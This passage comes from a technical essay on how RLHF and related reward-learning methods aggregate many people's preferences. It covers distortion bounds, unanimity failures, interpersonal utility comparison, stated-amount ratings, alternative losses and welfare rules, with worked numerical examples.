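This would be harmless if the developer could choose c. But if the original model almost never writes c, training can do little except make it write b instead of a. The average reward is 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b, so switching to b cuts it by a factor of 500.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the original model writes. With no mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be has distortion at most a constant factor above the best possible. The paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, as it is in the example. A developer can reduce the mismatch by asking raters to compare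 the model's own typical responses.

### The comparison between people behind the bounds

Limiting everyone's rewards to between 0 and 1 is a comparison between people, because it assumes that nobody's reward can be more than 1 on a scale that means the same for everyone. This assumption is weaker than range normalisation, since it allows someone's rewards to run only from 0 to 0.01. If some people could have rewards of up to 10 on that scale, the bound would change as if β were multiplied by ten. With β at 4, the Nash bound would rise from about 2 to 20. Someone who shares Jevons's doubts has no reason to accept any particular limit.

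Using the same β for everyone makes a second comparison between people. It means that if Ann and Ben choose equally reliably between two outcomes, they have the same amount at stake. As with Edgeworth's unit, the objection is that Ann may just be better than Ben at telling her pleasures apart.

Distortion is a ratio, so it also requires a meaningful zero. In the example where all pairs tied, the averages were 0.048 and 0.0095. If we measured every reward from a point 0.5 lower, the averages would be 0.548 and 0.5095, and the ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.08. If zero is the neutral point, the assumption also rules out unpleasant outcomes.

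### Unanimous preferences that the model gets wrong

If every response can have its own score, Bradley-Terry learning always respects unanimity, meaning that it scores y above x when everyone prefers y to x. This is because anyone who prefers x to some third response also prefers y to it, which gives y the higher Borda score. But a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below one that everybody likes less. This can happen with the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of other losses.

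This example adapts theirs. Each response has two features, s and t. Ann and Ben value a response at s + t, and Cal values it at −s. Each response has a variant with s lower by 0.01 and t higher by 0.02, so all three people prefer every variant to its original.

| Response | s | t | Ann and Ben | Cal | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.931 |
| variant of a | 1.99 | 1.02 | 3.01 | −1.99 | 0.928 |
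| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.505 |
| variant of b | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 | −0.99 | 0.502 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| variant of c | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

The model with the lowest loss scores each response at about 0.43s + 0.08t and ranks every variant below its original. Twelve of the 15 pairs contain clearly different responses, and Cal disagrees with Ann and Ben about all 12. The scores that best fit these pairs depend almost entirely on s. The three unanimous pairs have little influence because the responses in each are so similar that getting their order wrong hardly increases the loss.

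The mistake reduces welfare very little here, since each variant is only 0.01 better for each person. The theorem also doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Halpern and colleagues describe the model with fixed features as a convenient special case, because developers often train the features along with the rest of the reward model.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for some small neural networks. They also show that, under certain assumptions, unanimity holds for a weighted sum of features if the differences between the compared responses are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. In the example, the differences between variants and their originals were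 rarer and far smaller than the others. Even with data that meets these conditions, the model may contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

Another approach is to build unanimity into the method. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that guarantees it when a weighted sum of features can represent each person's ranking. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop this condition by letting each response's score deviate from the weighted sum. They look for the smallest total deviation that satisfies every unanimous preference. We can't calculate these deviations for new responses, so they also propose a method that penalises the weighted sum for ranking pairs wrongly. On one set of real preference data, this method produced about 16 per cent fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the usual Bradley-Terry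 fit.

### Where raters mostly agree

Halpern and colleagues accept that pooling has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. If raters are all estimating the same fact and their disagreements are random mistakes, we want a single score. That description fits the ETHICS workers, who judged for a typical person, better than it fits Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann can enjoy a concert more than a film, and Ben not, without either of them being mistaken.

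The larger the majority that prefers one outcome, the greater the differences in strength of feeling needed to outweigh it. Suppose nobody has more than R times as much at stake between x and y as anyone else. If the share of people who prefer x is more than R/(R + 1), x must have the larger total welfare. A 60 per cent majority guarantees this only if R is below 1.5, and a 90 per cent majority only if R is below 9.

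Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a related guarantee for Nash learning that depends on how far the best single lottery falls short of giving each person their own favourite. Suppose β is 4, people's own favourites would give them an average reward of 0.80, and the best single lottery gives 0.78. With unlimited data, the Nash lottery gives at least 0.76, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.38. If everyone in a group has the same favourite, the Nash lottery loses no average reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes to Shirali and colleagues the related result that RLHF departs from using the average of individuals' choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences are spread.

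Xiao and colleagues offer a different defence. If exactly one rater judges each pair of responses, and one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model gives that response the highest score. But the "majority" for each pair is then a single rater, who may not represent anyone else. If several raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's answer, the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. The Copeland rule avoids some of the Borda count's oddities but discards even more information about strength of feeling. In the 60–40 example, it ranks y above x in both populations.

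Brodkey and colleagues also tested pooling on judgements much closer to pleasure, the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They gave the learning methods only one simulated comparison from each person in the training data, not the ratings themselves. In each comparison, the person always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The researchers then used ratings from people outside the training data to measure welfare in six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age or knowledge of coffee. Every lottery had to stay close to serving all four coffees equally often.

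| How the coffee is chosen | Distortion in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, with one lottery for everyone | 1.28 |
| At random, with equal chances | 1.12 |
| Lotteries that depend on people's groups | 1.08 |

A loss of 1.28 is mild compared with the bound that Gölz and colleagues proved, which is infinite when choices are perfectly reliable. But the worst-served group would have done better with a random coffee. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues calculated all these figures by treating a point on one person's coffee rating as equal to a point on another's. They needed this common unit to check the results, although training on the comparisons didn't require one.

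## Recording strength of feeling and applying an explicit welfare rule

Developers could try to recover the information that pooled comparisons lose by asking people how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, or by asking each person more questions. They could also choose a welfare rule openly, instead of accepting whichever rule the training formula approximates. Both remedies depend on whether one person's numbers mean the same as another's.

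### How much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons can't reliably identify the best language model even when only one person's preferences count. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B words two other answers slightly better. Two people agree about which model gives the better answer to each prompt, but they care about the prompts to different degrees:

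| Prompt | Better answer | Value to Dee | Value to Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| First wording | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second wording | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better model overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.1 |

Dee and Eli give the same three answers, so a training method that uses only their answers must produce the same model for both, which will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons on these prompts wouldn't help. If we replace the three prompts with three people, we get the familiar problem that votes don't show how much each person has at stake.

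Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five raters for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse. They collected more than 25,000 of these amounts, and raters said each pair took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. Training then makes the difference between two responses' scores match the stated amount, so a large difference means that raters value the improvement highly, not just that their choice is predictable.

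In one test, raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts raters offered favoured a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts did so 92 per cent of the time and training on comparisons 33 per cent. After full training runs, the two methods ranked about the same share of new pairs correctly (52 and 51 per cent). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by the amounts offered, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. Training on amounts did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, which suggests that it gave more weight to the pairs that mattered.

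These results support using stated amounts to measure how one person's preferences differ in strength. They provide less evidence about whether a dollar represents the same strength of preference for different raters. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater however much the rater has already spent. But as in Lionel Robbins's example of the rich and the poor, a wealthy rater may offer $20 for one improvement and a student $2 for another, even though the student cares more about his improvement than she does about hers.

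Whitfill and Slocum then normalise variance by dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant leaves the preference between models unchanged. But only one rater judged each training pair, so dividing by five different standard deviations multiplies different pairs by different constants, which the theorem does not cover. If Ann's amounts have a standard deviation of $5 and Ben's have one of $1, her $5 improvement counts the same as his $1 one. That is right if Ann just tends to name larger sums, but wrong if she cares more or had more serious prompts to judge.

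Whitfill and Slocum say they aim to satisfy the developer's preferences, not to combine several people's. For that purpose, the raters only have to estimate what the developer would want. Anyone ranking outcomes by overall welfare, however, needs a reason to treat one rater's units as equal to another's.

### Asking for more choices

We can also infer strength of feeling from additional choices. Halpern and colleagues report that we can learn much more from each person's second comparison than from the first. We can see why by returning to the two populations that we couldn't tell apart using single comparisons. In both, people sometimes choose the outcome they like less.

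| | 60% prefer y by 1, 40% prefer x by 10 | 64% prefer x by 2, 36% prefer y by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that x wins | 56% | 56% |
| People who answer differently when asked twice | 24% | 13% |
| Outcome with the larger total | x | y |

If people answer afresh each time, the share who contradict themselves distinguishes the populations. But someone who prefers an outcome by 10 would choose the other about once in 22,000 attempts, so repeating the question wouldn't let us distinguish this person from someone who prefers it by 20. Pairs that differ only slightly are more informative, because even people with strong preferences may hesitate over them.

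According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to determine how preferences are distributed in the population, under mild conditions and if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A developer could then apply any welfare rule. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first response higher, because for each pair of people, one from each half, the product is 4 rather than 3. With only one comparison per person, we couldn't tell which response such a rule ranks higher.

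Asking people to pick the best of three outcomes also helps. Suppose that in one town everyone is indifferent between a, b and c, while in another half the people rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In both towns, choices between any two outcomes split evenly. But if people choose the best of all three, each outcome gets a third of the choices in the first town, and b gets none in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three choices can reveal nearly everything about how preferences are distributed, again under certain assumptions.

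These methods can recover Ben's intensities relative to the randomness in his own choices. To put Ann and Ben on one scale, we still have to assume that their choices are equally random. If Ben never makes mistakes, there is no randomness to use as a unit, and doubling all his utilities wouldn't change any of his answers.

Response times may also indicate strength of feeling, since people often decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. We can compare Ben's quick answers with his slow ones to learn which choices matter more to him. To compare his times with Ann's, we would have to allow for how fast each of them reads and how carefully each thinks.

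Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine ratings with comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item, whose score the model estimates. Their simulations first used ratings to identify promising items, then used comparisons, which take more effort, to separate the best ones. In the most favourable case, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both.

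This model could estimate Ben's scores and his neutral point from his answers alone. When applied to everyone's answers, it gives each item one score and assumes one neutral point, so it treats a real difference between Ann's and Ben's tastes as noise. In the simulations, the mixture estimates a shared score efficiently when one exists.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the usual anonymous comparisons but change the training loss. They explain that the Bradley-Terry loss gives the least weight to the people who care most when each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and the differences in features between responses follow a bell curve. The fitted scores then reflect an average of people's preferences, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. This variance is 0.25 for someone who picks each of two responses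 half the time, but only about 0.01 for someone who picks the same one 99 per cent of the time.

The sign estimator fits scores to agree with as many observed choices as possible, regardless of the size of the differences between scores. It recovers the order of responses by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If two responses have the same average utility, symmetry implies that each wins half the comparisons. Raising one response's average raises its win rate above half, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average.

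Symmetry is a strong assumption because it rules out cases where a majority's weak preference conflicts with a minority's strong one. In the population where 64 per cent prefer x by 2 and 36 per cent prefer y by 10, for example, the usual method and the sign estimator would both rank x above y, because both follow the majority when there are only two options.

The sign estimator did better than the usual method in a test where symmetry didn't hold. Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people by giving a language model real people's survey answers and asking how likely each person would be to prefer one response to another. The usual method's ranking differed from the simulated people's average preferences on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator's on about 8 per cent. Calculating that average required a common unit, which the researchers got by assuming that everyone's choices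 are equally random. The sign estimator recovers only an order for the whole group, not how strongly each person feels.

### Losses that imitate voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design training losses that imitate chosen voting rules. For the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest conflicts with people's own, the loss for each comparison is

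σ(−d/τ),

where d is how far the model scores the rater's choice above the other response, and τ is a small positive number. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 1 if the model disagrees with the rater and 0 if it agrees, so the total counts disagreements.

In practice, the sign estimator uses a smoothed loss, which is the same function apart from constants. The same training can therefore be described as estimating average utility or as taking a vote. The two give the same ranking if utilities are symmetric; otherwise, only the description as a vote is accurate.

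When a large error grows, the Kemeny loss increases much less than the Bradley-Terry loss. If a model ranks a pair wrongly and the difference in scores grows from 4 to 8, the Bradley-Terry loss doubles from about 4 to 8, while the Kemeny loss with τ = 1 rises only from 0.98 to almost 1. This makes the rule less sensitive to near-duplicates. In the earlier example of ten people, adding a rewording of response z moved x ahead of y under the Bradley-Terry loss. The ranking with the fewest conflicts keeps y first, because a majority prefers y to every other response.

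An and colleagues also imitate the Copeland rule by limiting how much a decisive win can add to a response's score. They tested both losses on invented preferences over five, seven or nine options. They acknowledge that their approach makes the trade-offs in the impossibility theorems explicit but doesn't remove them. Neither the Kemeny–Young nor the Copeland rule uses strength of feeling, so imitating either more closely won't bring the ranking closer to the utilitarian one unless majorities happen to favour the options with more total welfare.

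### Three welfare rules with the same results

To apply a welfare rule directly, a developer needs a number for each person. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts such numbers to help small groups agree on political questions. In total, 3,211 people in the UK took part in 746 groups. Each participant wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then used the opinions to write 16 possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement. The reward model resembles John Harsanyi's function V, but it uses a person's written opinion instead of their psychological characteristics.

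The system combined the predictions with a formula that covers a family of welfare rules:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α)).

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, and a higher α gives more weight to people with low agreement. When α is 0, W is the average. As α approaches 1, the formula ranks statements by the product of the uᵢ values, and as α grows without limit, by the lowest uᵢ. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that preferences are cardinal and comparable between participants.

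The system worked well when it used the average. Participants rated the best of its statements above the best opinion written by another member of their group 65 per cent of the time. When a group had been divided on a question, all its members agreed at least somewhat with the same statement in 41 per cent of cases. The statements also reflected individual opinions, since participants whose opinions the researchers secretly left out agreed with them less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

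In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements to maximise the average, the product or the lowest of the predicted scores. Participants rated the selected statements, and the researchers calculated all three measures of welfare from the ratings. No rule did best on the measure it was meant to maximise. The only difference that chance couldn't easily explain was the opposite of what was expected, since statements chosen for the highest average had a higher lowest rating than statements chosen to maximise the lowest score.

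Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing statements for their average agreement already raises the agreement of the least satisfied person, which leaves little for the other rules to improve. The candidate statements may also have been too similar for the rules to rank them very differently. They all came from one model trained on statements that people had rated highly, and the statement chosen as the best of 16 beat a random one only about 60 per cent of the time. Prediction errors could hide a further difference, because they partly cancel in an average, while the lowest score depends on the prediction for one person.

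Another possible explanation is the training data. The researchers turned each participant's seven-point ratings into pairwise comparisons between statements, kept the pairs that differed by at least two points, and trained the reward model to predict which statement the person preferred. The training never compares how strongly Ann and Ben agree with the same statement, so adding the same amount to all of Ben's scores would leave the training loss unchanged. As with the ratings of x and y, this could change the choice under the lowest-score rule but not under the average.

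One network produces everyone's scores, so the levels may still be somewhat comparable between people, but the experiment doesn't test this. It is therefore weak evidence that the choice of welfare rule makes no difference. A better test would use statements that the rules clearly rank differently, and would train the model on people's levels of agreement as well as their preferences between statements.

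### When one person's priorities conflict

Even one person's strength of preference may not reduce to a single number. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who have several priorities that can conflict. Someone deciding how a system should steer a runaway trolley may want it to save as many people as possible and also to save her mother. If her mother is on one track and 1,000 strangers are on the other, she may be unable to choose.

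The model adds up the considerations for each option separately. A person is indifferent if both totals are small, and conflicted if both are large and nearly equal.

| | Case for x | Case for y | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar snacks | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | indifferent |
| A painful dilemma | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | conflicted |

A standard reward model uses only the difference, so it treats the two cases alike. Methods that infer strength from inconsistent or slow answers have the same problem, because they treat hesitation as a sign that little is at stake. A hedonist can accept this if the pleasures and pains of an outcome cancel out. If Ann loves the music at a concert but has an aching back throughout, only the balance counts toward the utilitarian sum. But if her overall judgement also reflects loyalty to a friend who is performing, the difference no longer measures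 pleasure, and she may have no settled way to weigh pleasure against loyalty.

Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say that they can't decide. In their simulations, these answers considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. But some priorities don't fit into single comparisons. For example, someone who wants a system to spread harm fairly between groups can't say what it should do in one case without knowing what it does in the others. Flanigan and Si also distinguish conflict within a person from conflict between people. Ann can tell us how she wants to settle her own conflicts, but when her interests conflict with Ben's, someone else has to choose the rule.

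### Exaggerated ratings

If people know that their ratings will affect a decision, they have a reason to exaggerate. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cal, x led y by 17 to 16. Ben prefers y, and if he changes his rating of x from 3 to 0 and of y from 6 to 10, y wins by 20 to 14. If Ann and Cal respond by rating their own favourites 10 and the other outcome 0, y wins by 20 to 10. The sum is then equivalent to a majority vote, and the ratings no longer show strength of feeling, which they were meant to add.

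Normalising each person's numbers limits exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Charging people what they say they would pay could discourage it, but would also give the rich more influence. Whitfill and Slocum's raters didn't have to pay, but they had little reason to exaggerate because they were judging responses for an hourly wage.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines rules that remove the incentive to exaggerate. One approach is to consider only which option each person prefers in each decision, not how strongly they prefer it. For example, the system could answer each question as a randomly chosen person would. Nobody gains by misreporting under this rule, but the loss of welfare has no upper limit because the rule can favour a large majority's trivial preference over a small group's very strong one. The paper found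 that losses were limited in four sets of real choices, where large majorities with weak preferences didn't generally oppose small groups with strong ones.

The paper also considers a welfare floor, under which a developer maximises total welfare on condition that nobody does worse than they would if the system chose at random. This in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below that level. To test the floor, the researchers estimated the preferences of each of 2,387 people from that person's comparisons of language-model responses. Maximising total welfare without a floor left some people worse off than random choices would have. The floor prevented this but reduced average welfare, and most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

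The floor requires less information than the total because, like the head-count rule, it needs a dividing line for each person but no common unit. But several policies may keep everyone above the floor. To choose between them by total welfare, the developer again has to decide how much one of Ben's points is worth. In this study, that value depended on how consistently each person chose.
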